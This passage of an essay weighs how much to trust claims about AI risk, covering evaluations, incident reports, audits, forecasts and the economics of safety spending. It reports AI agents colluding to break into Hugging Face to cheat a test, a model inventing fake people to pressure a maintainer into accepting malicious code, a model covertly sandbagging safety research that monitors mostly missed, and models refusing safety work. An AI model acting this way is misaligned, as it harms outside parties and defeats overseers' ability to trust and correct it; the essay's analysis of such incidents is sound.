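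The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, because Anthropic had just promised up to $100 million in credits to people searching for them, and older models might have found the same flaws with the same funding. The volunteers who maintain curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms overall and better judges which flaws are serious.

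Epoch AI didn't run these tests itself but took scores from a government institute, the tests' developers and the AI companies. In one case, it couldn't confirm how a security firm had arrived at its numbers. Anyone can redo Epoch AI's calculation, but only someone with access to the model can rerun the tests behind it. OpenAI has paid Epoch AI to produce a mathematics test, and Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, has given it grants. Epoch AI would have had a reason to play down Mythos if it wanted to please OpenAI, and might have had a reason to play it up if it wanted to please Open Philanthropy, but its split verdict doesn't look like an attempt to please either.

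Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, access to the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI called it a step up over its predecessors. But, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported, AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. This assessment is more useful to a bank than "terrifying" or "hype", and the bank can use it without forming a view of Anthropic's motives.

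### Six days inside OpenAI

Hugging Face itself reported in July that an AI agent had got into some of its data and credentials, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Readers therefore don't have to rely on OpenAI to know that there was a break-in, but what the agents were trying to do is harder to check independently because OpenAI held the records.

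Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in those records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a hacking test, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

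METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed to seven questions, and could remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators could not question that model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

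The most reassuring part of the report is how the investigators tested their evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample couldn't show how many agents took part. They came back twice, and OpenAI gave them a much larger set that covered any agent that had used the main message board. They then chose 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had sent each one, and estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. If OpenAI had held back the worst transcripts, many of the messages would have had no matching sender in the set.

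They still had to take OpenAI's word that it hadn't edited the transcripts, though they saw no sign that it had. They also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and favoring the attackers' account, and they say they might not have noticed if it had lied.

A reader can therefore be confident that hundreds of agents cooperated in a real attack and somewhat less confident about why, but has no information about what in their training made them do it.

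### An institute reports on itself

Late that month, AISI noticed odd traffic leaving its research computers. It had been testing how well seven models could break into a simulated network, with internet access on and the companies' hacking safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorized actions by agents on the real internet, spread over 10 of 122 runs, with 17 of the actions taken by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

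Taxpayers fund AISI, and it needed nobody's permission to examine the runs because they were its own. But it does have interests, since it exists to find dangerous behavior and was also explaining its own mistakes here. It hadn't reconsidered internet access as models improved, nobody was watching the runs live, and faulty instructions sometimes led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Some of the evidence came from outside AISI. GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

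On October 23, AISI published a second report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published its own analysis. Anthropic restarted the model many times from one point in the record. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of these replays, and that three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. AISI repeatedly told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged that continuing would cause harm, but continued anyway.

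Anthropic and AISI both describe serious misbehavior by Anthropic's model in AISI's test, although Anthropic would have looked better if the test had been at fault and AISI had the opposite incentive. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either account alone, though they worked together on the review. Neither claims to know how often this would happen elsewhere. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and that it can't yet say how likely it is.

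### 153 novices in a laboratory

Many warnings about AI concern biological weapons, including the worry that a chatbot could coach a beginner through laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that resemble steps in making a virus, using harmless materials. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

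Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The people with AI got further on average and seemed to do better at growing cells, but both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Suppose a reader initially thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or make no difference. The trial had a 64% chance of finding nothing if AI doubled the odds, and about a 95% chance if it made no difference, so the null result lowers the probability of a doubling from 50% to 40%. For a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the same calculation gives 22%. The result is a reason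 to worry less about large effects from those models, but it provides almost no evidence about small ones. The models also date from mid-2025, which is long ago in this field.

The money came from the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, from Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing pandemics, and from the Packard Foundation. The AI companies presumably preferred a low number, while a funder of pandemic prevention has more to do if the number is high. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one seat on the advisory board that authorized publication, but neither controlled the design. The researchers registered their main question in advance, the people judging the samples didn't know who had used AI, and the code for the analysis is public. A reader who distrusts all the funders can rerun the statistics but can't repeat the experiment itself.

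One of the senior authors, who works for METR, later wrote that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, and METR (2026) published these reflections. METR exists to look for dangerous abilities in AI, yet it gave prominence to a finding that one of them was weaker than expected. That deserves the same credit as a company's admission that its product misbehaves.

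### Admissions against interest

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behavior, and the company did not find the exact cause.

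Outsiders who can use GPT-6 Astra could try matched tasks of their own. But only OpenAI has access to what its staff observed, knows what its monitors missed, and could examine earlier stages of the model to find that the gap had grown during training. The closest outside work is on other models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help. Refusals are easy to see, but a model that quietly does a bad job looks much like one that finds the job hard. AISI has pointed out that determining what a model will do is a harder scientific problem than determining what it can do.

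People generally believe a company more when it says something bad about itself, and a simple calculation shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a company whose model misbehaves would admit it 30% of the time, deny it 60% of the time, and otherwise keep quiet. If the model doesn't misbehave, the company would report the problem by mistake 1% of the time and deny it 90% of the time. A listener who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model misbehaves should raise that estimate to 77% after an admission, but lower it only to 7% after a denial.

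An admission is weaker evidence of honesty if the facts would have come out anyway. OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face attack secret once Hugging Face had noticed it. No outsider seems to have been about to reveal what OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra, so that report looks more voluntary. The report still benefits OpenAI, because a company that calls for regulation looks more credible when it admits problems. But if OpenAI had only wanted to look good, it could have chosen a more flattering admission than "our monitors mostly missed it". An admission against a company's interest is less likely to be dishonest, but it can still be mistaken. OpenAI measured the gap between 10% and 16% on its own tasks, and the measurement could be wrong for ordinary scientific reasons.

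When a company admits something embarrassing, the admission deserves extra credit, but that credit also shouldn't extend to any reassuring explanation that comes with it. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during three hacking tests, after a contractor's mistake had left the internet connected. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude apparently believed that everything it attacked was part of a simulation. The break-ins were real, but Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. When its staff edited the record of the worst incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 usually attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and says it should not have relied so heavily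 on what Claude said it believed.

There turned out to be four incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that it should have included. The company noticed the gap in August, while preparing material for METR to examine. It has since published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can now read what the model did and debate its reasoning. Only the few people with access to Mythos 5 can rerun the incident.

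### Forecasts with a date

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This claim was much easier to check than "AI will transform programming" because it had a number and a deadline. When the deadline came, AI was not writing 90% of the world's code. Amodei later said that the prediction had come true at Anthropic. He hadn't said whose code he meant, so he and his critics could disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

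To be checkable without trusting its source, a forecast needs a date, a threshold and someone other than the forecaster to judge it. The forecasts about the laboratory trial had all three, which is why we can say the experts were wrong about it. The forecasting tournament's question about the mathematics gold medal also had all three.

Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade also has a date, but waiting won't test it. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to check the estimate. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will barely distinguish a forecaster who put the risk at 10% from one who put it at 1%, because they gave survival a 90% and a 99% chance. A person who trusted the two equally at the start should then trust the first 48% and the second 52%.

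### "Too unreliable to inform policy"

In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask what could justify a probability of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but AI has caused no past extinctions to count, and other extinctions aren't similar enough to help. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a well-tested theory of how asteroids move, but there is no such theory of advanced AI. That leaves forecasters' judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can measure how good a forecaster is at judging events this rare.

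A forecaster can exaggerate the danger of rare disasters a hundredfold and still have a record that looks nearly perfect. Suppose he gives a 1% chance to each of 100 disasters whose real chance is 1 in 10,000. Almost certainly, none of them happens. The usual scoring method squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so his average penalty is 0.0001, while someone who said 50% every time would get 0.25.

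Narayanan and Kapoor worry about governments using risk forecasts to justify restrictions, though they don't conclude that the risk is zero. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do, for instance by forbidding them to publish a model's weights, owes them reasons they can examine, and "forecasters say 5%" isn't one. They prefer policies that make sense whether the risk turns out to be high or low.

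One reply is that nobody can avoid estimating the risk. An official who lets a company release a model is acting as though the risk is small enough, whether or not he writes down a figure, and writing one down lets others argue with it. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) similarly argues that numbers are a more precise way to express what people already mean by "unlikely" or "a real possibility". Some forecasters also have good records on one-off events that no formula covers, such as elections and wars.

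This answers the claim that such numbers are meaningless, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that they are unreliable. A good record on wars, which are fairly common, shows that a forecaster can tell 20% from 60%, but not that they can tell 0.1% from 5%. Alexander is right that the numbers express real beliefs, but Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that a legislator can't know which of those beliefs are reliable. Their objection applies to reassuring numbers as well, because someone who says the chance is negligible has no past cases, tested theory or track record to point to either.

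### From a checked incident to extinction

The claims that Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face would have sounded far-fetched a few years ago. A listener who accepts both still needs several more premises before either incident supports the claim that AI could kill everyone.

To accept the warning, a reader has to think that the behavior would persist outside tests in which the safeguards were switched off, and that training won't remove it. Anthropic says its latest live monitors reliably catch what its models did, but that is its own finding about its own monitors. On training, in a simulated version of one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is an improvement but still a lot. The newer models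 did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is wary of concluding much from the result.

He needs to think that future systems will have broader aims than these did, or that they could do enormous harm with aims just as narrow. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any aim beyond the task, and the agents at OpenAI were trying to pass an exam. Some people find this comforting, while others are alarmed that trying to pass an exam was enough to lead to what the agents did. He also needs to think that people will fail to stop such systems. A careful maintainer stopped Mythos 5, and AISI shut down all its runs within about an hour of the alarm, but AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

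The incidents are some evidence of catastrophic risk. Joseph Carlsmith's version of the argument predicts smaller failures before a large one, and the incidents proved wrong anyone who thought AI systems would never deceive strangers unless told to. But similar incidents would probably have happened even in a world where AI stays under control. If they were 90% likely in a world heading for catastrophe and 60% likely in a safe one, someone who gave catastrophe a 5% chance should raise that to about 7%.

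Forecasters have explicitly linked laboratory results to the risk of an outbreak. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, people who had made predictions about a laboratory trial thought that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The increase in risk is smaller than the increase in success, presumably because a malicious person needs more than laboratory skill to cause an epidemic. After the forecasters saw the original trial's actual result and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the danger moved closer together. That doesn't make the estimates right, but it does mean that evidence anyone can examine was influencing opinions that can't be checked directly.

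### Who could contradict the company

An audit can let outsiders check a company's claims if the auditor decides what to examine and what to publish. METR's agreement with Anthropic is better than the one it had with OpenAI in at least two ways. It initially runs for eight weeks instead of a few days, and it lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. METR can also look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. According to The Decoder, METR also wants to investigate independently whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. All of this is still voluntary, so a company that didn't like the last report can decline the next one. A law requiring audits would remove that choice.

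Audits also take time. The laboratory trial took eight weeks and cost $1.9 million, and METR notes that four leading models came out during it. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The senior author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests companies do before each release are reliable.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see things that a visitor can't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff were using for long tasks. The model failed in ways that none of the company's tests had caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. An outside auditor would have arrived only after OpenAI had decided there was something to audit. An evaluator inside the company might have seen the failures happen, or noticed a case that OpenAI decided not to mention.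 David Karpf worries about evaluators who hope to be hired by the company. That is a reason to choose and pay them some other way, but it doesn't make the company's unsupported word more trustworthy.

Whistleblower protections make a company's safety reports better evidence even when nobody uses them, because a company is less likely to publish a false report if any of 50 employees could safely contradict it. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to investigate, but it doesn't list independent evaluators among those recipients. Tomek Korbak says that OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator. A law meant to make private claims checkable would have to cover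 conversations like those, with some protection for real secrets.

Kumari reports that about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked in October for a registry of serious incidents. Unlike staged scenarios, a registry could show how often things go wrong in ordinary use, but only if it recorded the amount of use as well as the incidents.

The claim that a future AI system would kill everyone rests on argument for now, because nobody can inspect a system that hasn't been built. But before a company trains its next model, it can list the test results that would make it stop and give the list to someone who is free to publish it. Outsiders could then check whether the company got those results and whether it stopped.

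## How far distrust should lower belief, and what it leaves of the case for acting

Suppose a reader thinks an AI catastrophe is 10% likely, then decides that the AI companies' warnings, which had tripled her odds, were no evidence at all. (The numbers for her and the other imaginary people here are illustrative.) By the rule for testimony, she should divide her odds of 1 to 9 by three, which gives 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. If she thinks the warnings still deserve a likelihood ratio of 1.5, her estimate should fall only to about 5.3%.

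Some people who distrust the warnings put the probability of catastrophe far lower, at something like one in a million. Discarding testimony alone would take someone from 10% to that figure only if the testimony had multiplied their odds by about 110,000, as about 17 independent witnesses would if each doubled the odds. Someone who never trusted the companies that much needs another reason to go so low, such as evidence that AI systems are easy to control.

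A skeptic can reply that many people never had an estimate of their own for the warnings to triple. They heard that experts say 10% and adopted the figure. Their belief rests entirely on that testimony, so if they stop trusting it, they have to go back to whatever they would have thought without it, which may be one in a million.

This is correct, but he can't use his distrust to work out what he would have thought without the warnings. One way to get a prior is to use the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that, after n trials without a disaster, the chance of one on the next trial is 1 in n + 2. If he counts 1,000 major technologies, none of which ended humanity, he gets about 1 in 1,000. To get one in a million, he would have to count a million technologies. He can put the chance much lower for a malaria vaccine because he knows roughly what a vaccine does and how it could fail.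 He would need similar knowledge about AI to put its chance that low.

### Three people who say 10%

A plumber, an accountant and a nurse all think an AI catastrophe is 10% likely, but they got there in different ways.

The plumber started at 1 in 10,000 and had no evidence of his own, so only the warnings changed his estimate. The accountant started at 1% and considered evidence that outsiders have been able to check. She multiplied her odds by 1.5 for the break-ins by AI agents, by 2.5 for the speed of progress in mathematics and programming, and by 0.8 for reassuring results such as the laboratory trial in which AI hardly helped novices. Together these tripled her odds, and the warnings raised them further. The nurse started at 7% and listened to both sides, tripling his odds for the warnings and halving them for the reassurances.

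All three then stop trusting anyone with something to gain:

| | Prior | Checked evidence | Warnings | Reassurances | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 0.01% | none | × 1,100 | none | 10% | 0.01% |
| Accountant | 1% | × 3 | × 3.7 | none | 10% | 3% |
| Nurse | 7% | none | × 3 | ÷ 2 | 10% | 7% |

The distrust objection works almost completely on the plumber, whose estimate falls a thousandfold. But his new estimate is only as reliable as the 1 in 10,000 he started with, which he chose before he knew anything about AI. Checked evidence wouldn't raise his estimate much, since accepting the accountant's ratio of 3 would bring it only to 0.03%.

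The accountant's 3% may be a little high, because her pieces of evidence overlap. Agents that are better at programming are also better at breaking into computers. If the overlap means that the evidence only doubles her odds, she should be at 2%.

The nurse's estimate hardly changes because he discards testimony from both sides. Discarding only the warnings would have lowered it to 3.6%, and discarding only the reassurances would have raised it to 18%. He has to justify his 7% as much as the plumber has to justify 0.01%.

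The three of them agreed when they trusted other people, but now the nurse's estimate is 700 times the plumber's. They would have to settle that disagreement by arguing about how often new technologies turn out to be disastrous and how much AI resembles earlier ones, not by investigating anyone's motives.

### Worn brakes and an expensive garage

A driver can believe a mechanic who says the brakes are worn and still refuse to buy new ones from him. Before buying, the driver also needs to think that the new brakes will work and that no other garage would fit them for less. Similarly, someone can believe that AI is dangerous without agreeing that the people warning about it should get money, power or a protected market. A report that an AI agent broke out of a test is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it doesn't show that a particular charity spends its money well or that a particular license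 would stop unsafe models.

People can reject warnings of AI catastrophe and still accept some of the measures proposed to prevent it. In *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, two longtime defenders of technology who say they have no special knowledge of AI dismiss most talk of extinction. They point out that the alarming incidents happened in tests designed to push models to their limits, but they compare those tests to test flights, which show engineers what safeguards a plane needs before it carries passengers. They also think AI creates real new risks that companies and governments have to deal with, probably by fairly ordinary means.

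Others accept Amodei's warning but reject his proposals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics, including members of Congress who want to ban superintelligence, think he asks for too little. According to Common Dreams, Amodei says that stopping would let authoritarian states build it first, but that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI can't be built safely. That promise would be more credible if he said what evidence would convince him.

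To judge how suspicious to be of a remedy, a listener can ask what the warner would gain from it if AI turned out to be safe:

| Remedy | What the warner gains if AI is safe | What supporters have to show besides the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A grant to the warner's group | The whole grant | The group's work reduces the danger, and does so better than other uses of the money |
| Licenses that large firms can afford more easily | Fewer competitors | The licenses keep unsafe models off the market, and a cheaper rule wouldn't |
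| Outside audits | A small advantage, if the warner already pays for them | The auditors can find problems and are free to report them |
| A pause that binds the warner too | Lower costs, but a smaller lead over rivals | Rivals would stop as well, and developers would use the time to fix something |

Grants need the most evidence. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Cohen advises asking a claimant for proof before paying, advice that fits donations better than laws. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, gave up research to work on AI safety and set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more good than the institute's mathematics, at least in the short term. That admission makes him easier to believe, because someone who only wanted donations would be unlikely to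 recommend a treaty instead. Donors still have to decide whether the mathematics would help.

A licensing law can protect big companies even if the danger is real and everyone who wrote the law was honest. The newsletter amuseonx describes an imaginary country where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. The shortage of inspectors would block new bridges as effectively as a ban. To prevent such a shortage, the FRONTIER Act has the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, check every year whether there are enough AI verifiers and whether new ones can enter the market. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. Those models would no longer have to wait for private verifiers, but the government reviews could also cause delays.

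Sam Altman has proposed a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies. Axios reports that the forum would use access to markets and to the most advanced models as leverage. OpenAI makes some of those models, so the plan could give Altman's company influence over foreign governments as well as impose obligations on it. Supporters would have to show that the forum could refuse OpenAI a certificate.

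Self-interest is a weaker explanation for a pause that also restricts the person giving the warning, though the labs might welcome the savings. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the waiting period between models that Amodei has proposed. That is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he has suggested for the law, but Anthropic accepts the delay before its rivals do.

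*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further and proposes stopping the labs from building what they are racing to build. It cites Amodei's estimate of the risk to support a remedy he opposes. The labs' commercial interests can't explain this proposal. But a reader who gives no weight to Amodei's word can't count his estimate in favor of the agreement.

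Even people who agree about the danger can disagree about a ban, because they value the benefits of AI differently. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculated what chance of immediate extinction a society should accept in return for AI that made the economy grow by 20% a year. The result depended on how much extra income improves people's welfare, and nobody's honesty has any bearing on that. The acceptable chance was 59% if doubling people's income always makes them better off by the same amount, but about 7 in a million if extra riches soon add almost nothing to their welfare.

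### What an audit is worth

Paying to find out whether a danger is real can be sensible even for someone who thinks it probably isn't. Suppose an official is deciding whether to let a company release a model. She thinks the model has a 3% chance of doing $100 billion of damage. Delaying it for repairs would prevent the damage but cost $5 billion. The expected damage is only $3 billion, so without more information she should allow the release.

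Suppose an audit would flag about 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If it flags the model, she should think the model 33% likely to be dangerous, and delay it. If it doesn't, she should think the model about 0.6% likely to be dangerous, and allow it. Her expected losses fall from $3 billion to just under $1 billion, and most of what remains comes from dangerous models that the audit misses. The audit is worth about $2 billion to her, minus its price. That price could be small by comparison, since the laboratory trial of AI's help to novices cost $1.9 million.

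If she had started at 10% and had no audit, she would have delayed the model, at a cost of $5 billion. An audit would have cut her expected losses to $2.6 billion, so it would have been worth about $2.4 billion. Discarding the companies' warnings and moving from 10% to 3% therefore changes what she should do without an audit but hardly changes what she should pay for one.

An audit is worth nothing if no result would change her decision. With these numbers, that happens when her starting estimate is below about 0.3%, because she would allow the release even after an alarm. It also happens above 20%, because she would delay the release even after a clean result. An official who started at the plumber's 1 in 10,000 shouldn't pay for this audit.

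She should pay for the audit if the possible damage were $10 trillion. An alarm would then justify a delay even for her, and the audit would be worth about $550 million. But she needs a reason to believe the $10 trillion figure, because a speaker who can name any figure can make any audit seem worth its price.

An audit is a waste of money if the company chooses what the auditors see or the law gives officials no power to delay anything. Amodei's proposal for independent tests is therefore more valuable when combined with his proposal to let the government block unsafe models.

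### When the right amount to spend is nothing

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) asks the same question on a larger scale. US agencies value saving a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person. Americans gave up almost 4% of a year's economic output to limit Covid, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

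Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years' time, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of output every year, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. A reader whose estimate falls from 10% to 3.6% when she discards testimony is still well above Jones's 1%, if her estimate covers the same ten years.

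The model can also recommend spending nothing. That happens roughly when this product is less than 1:

share of the removable risk that a year's output would remove × number of years × value of the lives at stake from the removable risk, in years of output

With Jones's main assumptions, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3. If the spending is five times less effective, it falls to 0.6. In either case the government should spend nothing. Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

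Someone who accepts the 1% risk but thinks the people asking for money would waste most of it can reach the same conclusion as someone who thinks the danger is tiny. Jones has no measurements of how well the spending would work, and supports the 1% figure partly by citing experts, including the heads of AI companies. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones doesn't claim to know exactly what the right number is.

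### One person's chance and a government's

*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) rejects the common defense that AI safety work can't be a Pascal's mugging because a catastrophe is quite likely. In its example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in return for your wallet. The offer is still a mugging even though the chance of hell is 50%, because the chance that handing over your wallet will make any difference is minuscule. For someone deciding what to do, the important number is the chance that their own action averts the catastrophe.

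Thornley thinks this chance is high enough for AI, because nobody is more than about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI lab. This is not very convincing, since everyone else is just as close, including people who want the opposite, and a message may get lost in four retellings.

Readers of the post pointed out that the argument is usually about what governments should do, and Thornley agreed that this changes things. If the danger is large, it is reasonable to assume that a government could reduce it. Suppose the risk is 3%, and 10,000 people working on it would together reduce it to 2.7%. Each of them would have, on average, about a 1 in 3.3 million chance of averting the catastrophe, while a government that could hire all 10,000 would have about a 1 in 330 chance.

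In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply an ordinary government cost-benefit test to a ten-year package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The package would cost less than $400 billion, of which up to $10 billion might go to the AI measures. They assume it would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, that would save about 181,500 American lives, worth at least $646 billion. The package would pass the test even if only Americans alive today were counted.

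The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley say it seems plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours. If they did so in only one of every 2,000, the benefits would be worth $323 billion and the package might not be worth its cost. They think the true reduction is probably five times as large as they assumed, but that is also a judgment. A government's chance of averting a catastrophe isn't as tiny as the chance in Pascal's case, but it can still be too small to justify the spending.

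Individuals face the question of whether very small chances should count at all. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring them doesn't defeat the case for protecting the future. In one example, which a *Summary* of the paper retells, an asteroid is heading for Earth and people have many cheap defenses, each of which will probably fail. If each of 5,000 defenses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, launching them all stops the asteroid 99% of the time, but everyone dies if the people in charge of each one decide that their chance is too small to bother with.

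Ordinary safety work also guards against unlikely disasters. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and that fatal crashes from engine failure are much rarer. A pilot who skips one training session will almost certainly be fine, but nobody considers pilot training a case of Pascal's mugging.

One reader of that post objected that airlines know their odds from millions of flights, while a person thinking of moving into AI safety has to multiply several guesses together. Five guesses that could each be ten times too high give an answer that could be 100,000 times too high. In the example of the 10,000 workers, a 1 in 3.3 million chance of saving eight billion people is worth about 2,400 lives in expectation. Dividing that by 100,000 leaves about a fortieth of a life, and most careers could do more good.

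Small contributions also add up only if they push in the same direction. A pilot's training practically never causes a crash, but people who work on AI safety accuse one another of making a catastrophe more likely, for example by helping a careful company build stronger models. Thornley agrees that anyone entering the field should weigh the chance of causing a disaster against the chance of preventing one. A person who joins an AI lab to make it safer therefore needs better evidence than a voter who supports outside audits. The voter gives up very little, and an audit is much less likely to make a dangerous model worse.
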